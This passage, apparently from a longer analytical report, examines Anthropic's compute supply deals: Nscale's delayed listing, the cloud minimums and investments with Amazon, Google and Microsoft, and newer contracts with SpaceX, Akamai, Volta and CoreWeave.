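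News stories often call this a "$35 billion listing". The $35 billion is the value Nscale hoped investors would put on the entire business, and the company planned to raise less than a tenth of that.

The first sign of a delay came on 10 November, when The Telegraph reported that Nscale executives were considering postponing the listing until 2027. Reuters repeated the report in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) but could not confirm it. Two days later Nscale filed its amended prospectus, so it was at least keeping open the option of listing sooner.

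Firmer press reports on 3 and 4 December said Nscale now aims to list in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, although people familiar with the plan say the date could still move earlier or later. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to investors' weaker confidence in AI construction and setbacks at Nscale's British and Norwegian sites.

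Price was another obstacle. Nscale's managers wanted a valuation above $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to 东方财富网. The investors' range was still above Nscale's $14.6 billion valuation in March, but they seem to have been unwilling to pay for Monarch before it was financed.

The delay makes Monarch harder to finance, since a listing would also have helped Nscale borrow from a wider group of lenders. Nscale had said that it had enough cash to last at least 12 months, but in November it revised this to say that it would need more funding in 2027.

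Nscale has begun to save money. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told staff in November that hiring would stop for several months except for key jobs, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). The company had grown from about 300 employees to 1,100 during the year. The pause mainly affects office staff and spares the people building data centers. If the shares start trading in March, Nscale will have about nine months before Anthropic's first machines are due.

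## The cloud contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have worked with Anthropic for longer than Nscale, a newcomer among its suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with the three companies, about six times the most it could pay Nscale. None of them has Nscale's trouble raising money, but they pose different risks because all three own part of Anthropic and sell AI products that compete with Claude.

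### What Anthropic has promised to spend

The latest minimums come from the version of the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them and calculates the yearly averages. The capacity figures below come from announcements and press reports.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | Main chips | Announced capacity |
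| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | TPUs | 5 GW over five years |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Trainium | up to 5 GW |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Nvidia GPUs | up to 1 GW |

These figures go out of date quickly. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the 26 October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

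The Amazon contract closely matches what the companies announced in April 2026. Anthropic said then that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The deal covers Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors and three generations of its Trainium chips, with an option to buy later generations. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips and expected to have nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026.

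Google's deal grew in stages. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) described a plan for up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. In early April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced several more gigawatts starting in 2027, partly as a cloud service and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. Later that month Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put Google Cloud's part at five gigawatts over five years, with more possible. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice.

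Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity, which Google and other suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments because the final bill depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives. Google could therefore collect far more than its minimum. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. That figure may have included some of this later capacity, though Zinner could not establish whether it covered the same agreements.

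The Microsoft contract is the smallest and the oldest. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and could contract for up to one gigawatt more. The capacity runs on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The minimum spend is now 50% more than the announced $30 billion, probably because Anthropic has taken up some of the extra capacity. The spending period began in November 2026, a year after the companies signed. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, though it isn't clear whether any of that was meant for Anthropic.

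### How much capacity the minimums would buy

The minimums look small compared with the announced capacity. At the price Anthropic is paying Nscale, about $16.2 million per megawatt per year, Amazon's minimum of $11 billion a year would pay for roughly 680 megawatts, Google's for about 1,020 and Microsoft's for about 415. Amazon's minimum would not cover the nearly one gigawatt that Anthropic expected to have by the end of this year.

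Part of the explanation may be that Amazon and Google are cheaper. They design their own chips and don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the April announcement that its chips offer "high performance at significantly lower cost". But even at half of Nscale's price, five gigawatts would cost about $40 billion a year, nearly four times Amazon's minimum.

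The gap makes more sense if both companies expect Anthropic to spend more than the minimum. Capacity also arrives gradually, so Anthropic won't be paying for five gigawatts in the early years. A low minimum suits Anthropic because it can expand its use over time without promising to pay for all the capacity now. Amazon's promise of "up to" five gigawatts is also loose, so neither that figure nor the $110 billion is a good forecast of what Anthropic will receive or spend.

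### What Anthropic owes if it uses less

Anthropic has to meet all three minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing, as quoted by Zinner. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short, it pays the difference, which lawyers call a true-up. For example, if Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion. The contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions, so the real bill might be lower.

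Anthropic can't end a contract if demand for Claude is weak. It can do so only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With Microsoft, it can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. But Sean notes that these suppliers, like Nscale, earn the money only as they deliver the capacity.

These terms are unusually firm, at least among contracts whose terms are public. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a stock-news site's tally of AI compute contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and no other buyer's. Other buyers may have equally firm terms that aren't public. Anthropic had to describe its terms in a filing to sell shares to the public, and its rival OpenAI has made no such filing.

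### Supplier, shareholder, competitor and customer

Amazon rents Trainium chips to Anthropic and owns a large stake in it. It also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, a service that offers businesses AI models from several companies. More than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock, and Amazon says its own developers use Claude too. Amazon also backs OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a $100 billion cloud deal with it two months before Amazon's April deal with Anthropic.

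Of the three cloud providers, Google competes most directly with Anthropic, through its Gemini models. According to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*, Claude was outselling Gemini among businesses, and Google's AI lab had set up a "strike team" to catch up with Claude in coding. Google Cloud still sells Claude to thousands of customers.

Microsoft offers Claude to businesses through its Foundry service and uses it in several of its Copilot assistants. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, more than five times Anthropic's minimum commitment.

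Google is financing a company that is taking its customers, but it also earns money when Claude succeeds. It rents TPUs to Anthropic, takes a share of Claude sales made through its cloud, and owns Anthropic stock that rises in value. Google therefore recovers some of the money it loses when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude. If Gemini wins, Google loses part of an investment it can easily afford. Claude gives Amazon and Microsoft a similar hedge, along with a popular product to sell to companies that already use their clouds.

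In April, Anthropic (2026) described Claude as the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) offered on all three of the largest clouds. This also benefits customers, because a business that already buys from Amazon can add Claude without signing up with a new supplier.

### The funding that comes with the contracts

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and another $5 billion in April 2026. It said it might invest up to $20 billion more, depending on "certain commercial milestones". According to Zinner, $15 billion of that becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also has an option to join later funding rounds, which Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in Amazon's quarterly report. This option probably accounts for the other $5 billion.

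Unlike Zinner, Cape Fear reads that report as saying that the money becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, which would mean Amazon controls the timing. The two accounts may describe two sides of the same event, in which Amazon installs the machines and Anthropic takes them over. Either way, Anthropic can borrow more at about the time its bills from Amazon go up. But if Amazon delivers late, Anthropic will probably get the money late too. The credit expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing and about seven years before the cloud contract ends.

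A cap limits Amazon's ownership of Anthropic to 12% unless Amazon waives it. When new financing would push Amazon over the limit, the excess stays as an interest-free loan instead of turning into shares. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older loans that were supposed to convert into shares but didn't because of the cap.

Those loans are worth far more than $6.2 billion because they convert into shares at prices set when Anthropic was much smaller. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion at the end of September, or $79.44 per share. That implies about 1.84 billion shares, which cost Amazon around $3.40 each, compared with the $83 the public paid in November.

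Amazon also had $92.5 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares, bringing its loans and shares to a total of $238.7 billion. By the same calculation, that total equals about 3.5 billion shares, or roughly a fifth of the company. The 12% cap limits how many shares Amazon formally owns, but Amazon gains or loses about as much as an owner of 20% would.

When the older loans come due, Amazon has an unusual right to recover them by subtracting the debt from payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon has little apparent reason to want $6.2 billion back instead of shares worth more than twenty times as much, so this right would matter mainly if Anthropic's value collapsed.

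In April, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would invest $10 billion immediately, valuing Anthropic at $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. The contracts that Anthropic filed in October support this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding.

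Zinner, working from the prospectus, gives a smaller figure, $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. It isn't clear what happened to the other $10 billion. Access depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Anthropic had not used any of the money by the end of June. The available amount also falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its right to buy shares alongside the IPO. Google and Microsoft, but not Amazon, were among the seven companies that bought shares privately at the time of the IPO (Anthropic, 2026). If Google's purchase counted against the limit, as little as $10 billion could remain available.

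If Anthropic's sales fell below the revenue target, Google could defer its payments just as Anthropic was struggling to meet its cloud minimums. Google's $20 billion is therefore useful for growing faster, but Anthropic can't count on it in a slump. Anthropic says it has beaten the revenue targets in the past.

Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion as part of the same announcement. Microsoft has not announced a further line of credit like Amazon's or Google's.

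### One dollar's round trip

If Amazon pays Anthropic one dollar for new shares and Anthropic spends it renting Amazon's Trainium chips, Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue. If the chips, building and electricity cost Amazon 60 cents (a made-up figure), it also records 40 cents of profit. Amazon has its dollar back and still owns the shares, but has spent 60 cents providing the service. Its cloud results alone would show a dollar of new demand, but not that Amazon supplied the money.

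The demand is real, because Anthropic used the machines. If customers pay two dollars for the requests it answers with them, Anthropic can rent the machines again without Amazon's help. If customers pay nothing, somebody has to invest another dollar to keep Amazon's revenue from falling.

The amount the three companies have invested in Anthropic can be compared with the amount Anthropic has promised to spend with them. This comparison doesn't trace individual dollars, because Anthropic could spend Amazon's money on Google's chips or leave it in the bank. The table excludes the shares that Google and Microsoft bought at the IPO and Amazon's $5 billion option. Google's total includes about $3 billion from before 2026, an amount implied by The Next Web's figures.

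| Company | Invested or promised outright | Conditional money | Cloud minimum | Investment as share of minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $13 billion | up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion | 12%, or 25% with the conditional money |
| Google | about $13 billion | up to $20 billion | $121.3 billion | 11%, or 27% |
| Microsoft | up to $5 billion | none announced | $44.9 billion | 11% |
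| Total | about $31 billion | up to $35 billion | $276.2 billion | 11%, or 24% |

Even if Anthropic spent all of each cloud provider's investment on its contract with that provider, it would need other money to cover about three quarters of the contract minimums. The actual share is higher because Anthropic spent some of the older investment before these contracts began.

### Do circular deals inflate demand?

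Many observers worry that cloud companies are partly paying for their own sales through these arrangements. In *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026), Axios set Google's investment beside Anthropic's promise to spend $100 billion with Amazon and wrote that "the AI financing circle keeps circling". Observers fear that investors will take fast-growing revenue and long order books as evidence of demand, and finance more data centers than real customers will ever need.

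The order books depend heavily on a few buyers. In AIStockWire's tally, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of $1.57 trillion in signed AI compute contracts. The site counts contracts at face value, including maximums that may never be reached, so the exact share isn't reliable. It puts Amazon's contracts with the two companies at $248 billion. According to Sean, Amazon reported a cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September. If the two figures are comparable, more than two fifths of Amazon's backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both.

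This also concentrates Amazon's potential losses. Its stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice the cloud minimum. If Anthropic ran into serious trouble, Amazon could lose expected cloud revenue and much of its investment at once, and might be left with data centers full of chips it had installed for Anthropic.

The strongest evidence against the worry is that Anthropic's revenue from customers has grown enough to cover its compute costs. In the first half of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of the bill. A year later, Zinner reports, these costs were 55% of revenue, which left money for salaries and other costs.

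Anthropic also seems to have kept most of its investors' cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic still has the money, it can't have gone back to Amazon or Google as cloud spending.

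This is a good answer for the period it covers. But in the third quarter, compute and infrastructure rose to 58% of revenue, from about 48% in the second, because the compute bill grew by 77% while revenue grew by 47%. One bad quarter doesn't prove that the demand is circular, and revenue of $17.0 billion was still well above the compute bill of $9.9 billion. But most of the spending under the cloud contracts hasn't happened yet, and the figures for early 2026 don't show whether customers will pay for it in 2030.

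Some of Anthropic's revenue may also be less independent than it looks, because its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Claude themselves. Cape Fear Advisors note that about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from two of its investors. A similar share at Anthropic would not change the conclusion much. Sales through Bedrock or Google Cloud are different because the money comes from outside businesses, even though it reaches Anthropic through an investor.

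On this evidence, a fairly small part of the demand is circular. The more serious problem is that so many of the cloud companies' future sales depend on two young AI companies continuing to grow, which would be true even if Amazon and Google had never invested in either.

### Depending on competitors

Anthropic tells investors that its relationship with the three cloud companies is "multifaceted and complex". The companies could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic also warns in the filing that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies", Forlini reports.

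Anthropic's cloud providers can learn about its plans from its orders, without reading its files. They know how much capacity it has ordered, what kind, and when it is due. A very large block of tightly connected chips suggests a new training run, and extra capacity in Asia suggests a sales push there. Google could find that information helpful in planning Gemini.

Anthropic deliberately shares technical knowledge with Amazon. Amazon says that engineers from the two companies talk almost every day, and that Anthropic's experience of training Claude helps shape future Trainium chips. Anthropic gets chips that suit its models better, but Amazon says its other customers, which now include OpenAI, also benefit from the improvements.

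The suppliers' shareholdings give Anthropic some protection. Amazon has a strong reason to keep Anthropic supplied with chips, because it has $238.7 billion at stake. Google has a similar reason, though it is less visible because Alphabet's accounts refer to Anthropic only as "a private company". Microsoft has the weakest reason of the three, with a smaller known investment in Anthropic and a much larger cloud contract with OpenAI.

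Anthropic has less influence as a customer than the size of its contracts suggests. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that its yearly commitments equal about 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. If chips ran short, each company could deliver less capacity to Anthropic than agreed without losing much of its total revenue.

The cloud companies can't use their shares to outvote Anthropic's management. They hold mostly Class N stock, which Anthropic says has no voting rights except where the law requires them. Google also can't own more than 14.99% of Anthropic. The cloud companies' influence comes mainly from the chips they supply and from the conditions on their funding.

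Anthropic can move some work from Trainium to TPUs or GPUs if one supplier falls short, but it would still owe that supplier the minimum payments. For example, if Google technically met its contract while keeping its newest TPUs for Gemini, Anthropic would have to rent better machines elsewhere while still paying Google.

According to Rijo, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. That spending helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

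## Deals with SpaceX, Akamai, Volta and other newer suppliers

Most of that expensive short-term compute probably came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok AI models and owns large data centers. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Anthropic spent almost exactly that much on short-term compute in the same quarter, and Bloomberg later identified it as the customer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and judged the link sound but not certain.

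Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by the end of 2029. That is nearly as much as its minimum commitment to Google, in less than half the time. Its deals with Akamai, Volta and CoreWeave total less than $19 billion.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX had wanted to use Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centers because data took too long to travel between them and the chips didn't match. Those problems matter much less for serving customers than for training, so the site could still be very useful to Anthropic.

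Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Two weeks later, when SpaceX filed to sell its own shares, it disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

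By then the deal also covered part of a newer site, Colossus II. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, the chips there are Nvidia GB200s, from the generation before Vera Rubin. In its final prospectus in June, SpaceX put the total across both sites at about 325,000 GPUs.

At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic is paying SpaceX about $46,000 a year per GPU, or $5.27 an hour. The estimate for Nscale was $48,000 a year, but Nscale's chips will be newer and should do much more work. SpaceX looks even more expensive when the deals are compared by power. Colossus 1 draws about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, so 325,000 GPUs would need roughly 440 megawatts, at a price of $34 million per megawatt per year, about twice Nscale's. The GB200s draw more power than older chips, so the real figure is probably lower than $34 million, though still above Nscale's.

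Anthropic was paying extra for speed. It could start using SpaceX's chips in May 2026, while Nscale's won't be ready until late 2027.

### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

Anthropic kept adding to its SpaceX deal over the summer and autumn. At the end of September, Reuters reviewed IPO documents in which the deal's maximum value was $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). It had risen to $120.5 billion when Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October.

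Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should happen in December 2026. That is two and a half times the June rate. Three months at the full rate would come to about $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter.

Forlini reports that the chips are Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX. Cape Fear doesn't give a new chip count for the October terms, but $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs at June's price. Many of them would probably have to come from Colossus II. IT之家 reports that Musk plans to have more than a million GPUs running there by the end of the year, with most of the newer ones from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If that expansion runs late, some of Anthropic's capacity may be late too.

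The enlarged deal's end date is unclear. The May contract ran to May 2029, but Cape Fear calculates that Anthropic wouldn't reach $120.5 billion until the second half of that year. Either the end date has moved, or the maximum includes between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion that Anthropic may never spend.

Musk has suggested that the deal could get much bigger. In late November, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported his comment that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, as much as Amazon and Google together have announced for it. At Nscale's price, this would cost $162 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Musk was describing possible demand, and SpaceX has a reason to overstate it because it has data centers to fill.

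### Ninety days' notice

The right to cancel survived the later deals, but both companies now have to wait longer before using it.

Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, so the arrangement could have ended by early November. Under the October terms, one agreement cannot be canceled until January 2027 and another until March 2027. After that, either company can end them on 90 days' notice. At the earliest, Anthropic could leave the first agreement in April 2027 and the second around the end of May.

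This makes the $120.5 billion different from the cloud minimums, which Anthropic owes however much it uses. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay the full rate for four to seven months from December, depending on the agreement and the exact dates. That would add between $12 billion and $22 billion to what it has already paid. The rest of the $120.5 billion is the cost of staying until 2029.

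SpaceX can leave on the same terms. In late May Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease, which matches the three months plus 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce.

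A few days later, SpaceX had to explain this clause to the SEC. Companies selling shares must generally publish any contract on which their business substantially depends, and the SEC's staff asked why SpaceX hadn't published its agreements with Anthropic. Cape Fear recounts that SpaceX said it didn't depend on them, since either side could leave on short notice and SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

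If SpaceX is right, it could drop Anthropic as a customer without losing much money, and Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that it normally arranges 12 to 18 months ahead. SpaceX would have a reason to do so if Grok needed the chips.

But SpaceX's argument has weakened since June. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied more than a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and its monthly payments are still rising. Even in a shortage, SpaceX would find it much harder to replace a customer that pays $9.3 billion a quarter than one that pays $3.75 billion. SpaceX therefore looks unlikely to end the deal suddenly in 2027. A price change seems more plausible, because either company can threaten to leave. Anthropic can ask for a discount if the market rent for GPUs falls, and SpaceX can ask for more if it rises.

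### Akamai and computing close to the user

Akamai built its business on delivering other companies' web pages and videos quickly. On 7 May 2026, in its first-quarter results, Akamai (2026) announced that an unnamed leading American developer of frontier models had committed to spend $1.8 billion on its cloud services over seven years.

Bloomberg identified Anthropic as Akamai's customer the next day, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic wanted the capacity to meet fast-growing demand for its software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai would not comment beyond its announcement.

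The contract averages $257 million a year. Anthropic will pay SpaceX the same amount every two and a half days at the full rate. At Nscale's price, $257 million a year would rent about 16 megawatts.

OODA Loop's *Anthropic signs $1.8bn cloud contract with Akamai* (2026) reports that Akamai's chief executive, Tom Leighton, called the contract the largest customer deal in the company's history. Akamai's cloud infrastructure business had revenue of $95 million in the first quarter, and the new contract could add an average of $64 million a quarter. Akamai's shares rose 27% in a day, according to The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years*. In August, Akamai (2026) said the multi-year cloud contracts it had signed so far in 2026 were worth more than $2.8 billion in total. The Anthropic contract made up nearly two thirds of that.

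Akamai, a content-delivery company, keeps copies of popular files on servers in many cities so that users' requests travel only a short distance. Leighton told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Claw Times, that the company has equipment in 4,300 places across 700 cities and now wants to run AI close to users too.

A large campus can't offer that, however many chips it has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Sydney is nearly 16,000 kilometers from West Virginia, so a request and its reply spend at least 160 milliseconds on the way. Nobody will notice this delay when waiting ten seconds for a long written answer, but it adds an awkward pause to every turn of a spoken conversation. If an AI agent exchanges a hundred messages, one after another, with a program on the user's computer, the distance adds at least 16 seconds.

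A site of a few megawatts may also fit into an existing building with an ordinary grid connection, and a fire or power cut there affects only a small part of the network. Local sites could help Anthropic sell to customers whose data has to stay in their own country.

Akamai's network can't replace a data center campus, because chips scattered across 700 cities are no use for an ordinary training run. Even answering a single request with a very large model can take a group of closely connected GPUs, and many of Akamai's 4,300 locations are probably too small for that equipment. Anthropic's share is more likely to be in a limited number of Akamai's larger sites. It isn't clear how much of the $1.8 billion is for AI chips. Some of it could be for ordinary processors, which handle web traffic and run the tools that Claude uses.

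### Volta and the campus in Norway

Bloomberg reported on 4 August 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years for computing power. The deal also depends on a second company, because Volta doesn't own the building that houses the computers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts Volta's age from its public launch, but two former executives of the investment company Brookfield had founded it earlier in the year. Volta had raised $300 million from investors including Nvidia and Michael Dell, at a valuation of $2.4 billion.

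The computers will go into a hydropowered data center in Tydal, Norway, owned by Bitdeer, a Singapore company that also mines Bitcoin. On the same day as Bloomberg's report, Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had leased 121 megawatts there to Volta for 16 years, and described the final customer only as a leading AI lab. Neither Anthropic nor Volta had publicly confirmed the $10 billion contract, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*.

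Bitdeer owns the campus and must finish the building and supply it with power. Volta rents the space and must finance the Nvidia chips, while Dell provides the technology. Anthropic buys a finished computing service from Volta and has no known contract with Bitdeer.

Each contract depended on the others. The lease had not yet taken effect when Bitdeer first announced it on 29 June. Bitdeer (2026) warned that its unnamed tenant still had to complete agreements with a customer and suppliers. The customer agreement was probably Anthropic's contract.

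Bitdeer aims to start the lease on half the space by 31 December 2026 and on the other half by 31 March 2027. The site will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, as in the Nscale deal, but Anthropic could have them up to a year earlier than under that deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* (2026) gives the capacity as 133 megawatts. That is Bitdeer's figure for the total power supply, of which 121 megawatts is for the computers.

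### Whether Volta can pay its bills

If all of Anthropic's $10 billion is for Tydal, it will pay about $13.8 million per megawatt per year, 15% less than at Nscale. The companies haven't disclosed whether Volta will also use other sites. If it does, the price at Tydal would be lower.

Volta's rent is a small part of its costs. The lease is worth $4.7 billion over 16 years, or about $290 million a year on average, plus electricity. The rent rises by 3% a year, so Volta will pay less at first, an average of around $250 million a year over the first six years.

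The chips cost much more. At the price in Nscale's planning documents, enough of them for 121 megawatts would cost about $4.2 billion, including the equipment that connects them. Volta has raised far less than that from investors, so it has to borrow. In late August, JPMorgan was approaching lenders about $5 billion of debt for Volta (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*). Volta had already announced a $5 billion program with Azora, a Spanish asset manager, and it isn't known whether the debt is part of that program or separate from it.

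If Volta borrowed $5 billion at 8% and repaid it in equal installments over six years, it would owe lenders $1.1 billion a year. After those payments and $250 million in rent, it would have roughly $300 million left of the $1.67 billion a year that Anthropic pays. Electricity might take $60 million of that at $50 per megawatt-hour, with the rest available for staff and other expenses. On these assumptions, Volta could cover its costs without another customer, as long as the machines start on time and keep running.

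Anthropic's contract ends after six years, but Volta can't leave its lease without a fee until year ten. If the 3% increases apply every year, Volta's rent for the four years in between will be about $1.2 billion. Volta will need Anthropic to renew, or another customer willing to pay enough for chips that will by then be six years old.

Bitdeer expects some protection against this. JPMorgan and another large bank are supposed to arrange about $1.3 billion of letters of credit, which are promises by a bank to pay if its customer doesn't. That is close to Volta's rent for the four uncovered years, though this may be a coincidence. Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta doesn't get the letters on schedule. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) shows that Bitdeer still listed the lease among its highlights on 10 November. This suggests the deal was on course, but it doesn't show whether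 Volta had the letters or the loan.

### Who loses if one company fails

Bitdeer could fail to finish the campus. In August it still had to spend about $500 million on the project and planned to borrow more. It had less than $300 million in cash at the end of March, against $1.9 billion of debt, and it lost $125.5 million in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). If the building were late, Volta could be paying interest on billions of dollars' worth of chips it had nowhere to install. Anthropic probably wouldn't have to pay for a service it wasn't receiving, but the terms aren't public.

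Volta could also run out of money. Its shareholders would lose their investment first, and the lenders might then have to recover what they could from the chips. Bitdeer would still own the building and could claim unpaid rent from the banks, up to the limit of the letters of credit. The banks would try to recover this money from Volta, which might have none left. Anthropic could lose its capacity, but the lenders and Bitdeer would both have good reason to find another company to run the machines, because GPUs with a paying customer are worth far more than GPUs that have to be unplugged and sold.

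The largest losses would come if Anthropic stopped paying. All 121 megawatts are for Anthropic, so Volta would have no other income from the site. It would soon miss its loan payments, and most of the loss would probably fall on its lenders. The lenders could sue Anthropic only if the loan contracts gave them Volta's rights, as such contracts often do.

Anthropic seems to have less to lose from a failure at Tydal than Volta's lenders do, unless it has paid a large deposit. But it can't do much to prevent one. It relies on Volta to supervise a building contract that Anthropic isn't a party to, and Volta has no record of completing a project this size.

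### CoreWeave and the terms side by side

CoreWeave, a more established neocloud than Volta, announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic on 10 April 2026, before any of the deals above. Press reports valued it at about $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings in July and found no mention of Anthropic, so the amount rests on those reports. At Nscale's price, $6.8 billion would rent about 140 megawatts for three years or 84 megawatts for five.

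The table lists the most that Anthropic is expected to pay under each deal. Dashes mark gaps in the public reporting.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Capacity | Start | Right to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | more than 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus II | May 2026, with full delivery expected in December 2026 | either side, on 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |
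| Volta | about $10 billion | six years | 121 MW at Tydal | building due in two halves, by 31 December 2026 and 31 March 2027 | — |
| CoreWeave | about $6.8 billion | multi-year | — | — | — |
| Akamai | $1.8 billion | seven years | — | — | — |

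## Leased chips and dedicated data centers

Nscale, SpaceX and the big cloud companies sell Anthropic a finished service. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic instead leases chips and buildings through separate contracts and pays other companies to put them together and run them. Anthropic expects the program to "represent a growing share" of its compute investments, Forlini reports. The biggest known Direct contract is a five-year lease of Google-designed TPUs for $125.2 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google's cloud.

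### How a Direct site comes together

A partner first finds a site with power, then borrows against Anthropic's long lease to construct the building. During construction, Anthropic arranges the chips, usually by leasing them from a finance company that buys them. An operator then installs the chips and keeps the site running. Anthropic pays separately for the building, the chips, the operator and the electricity.

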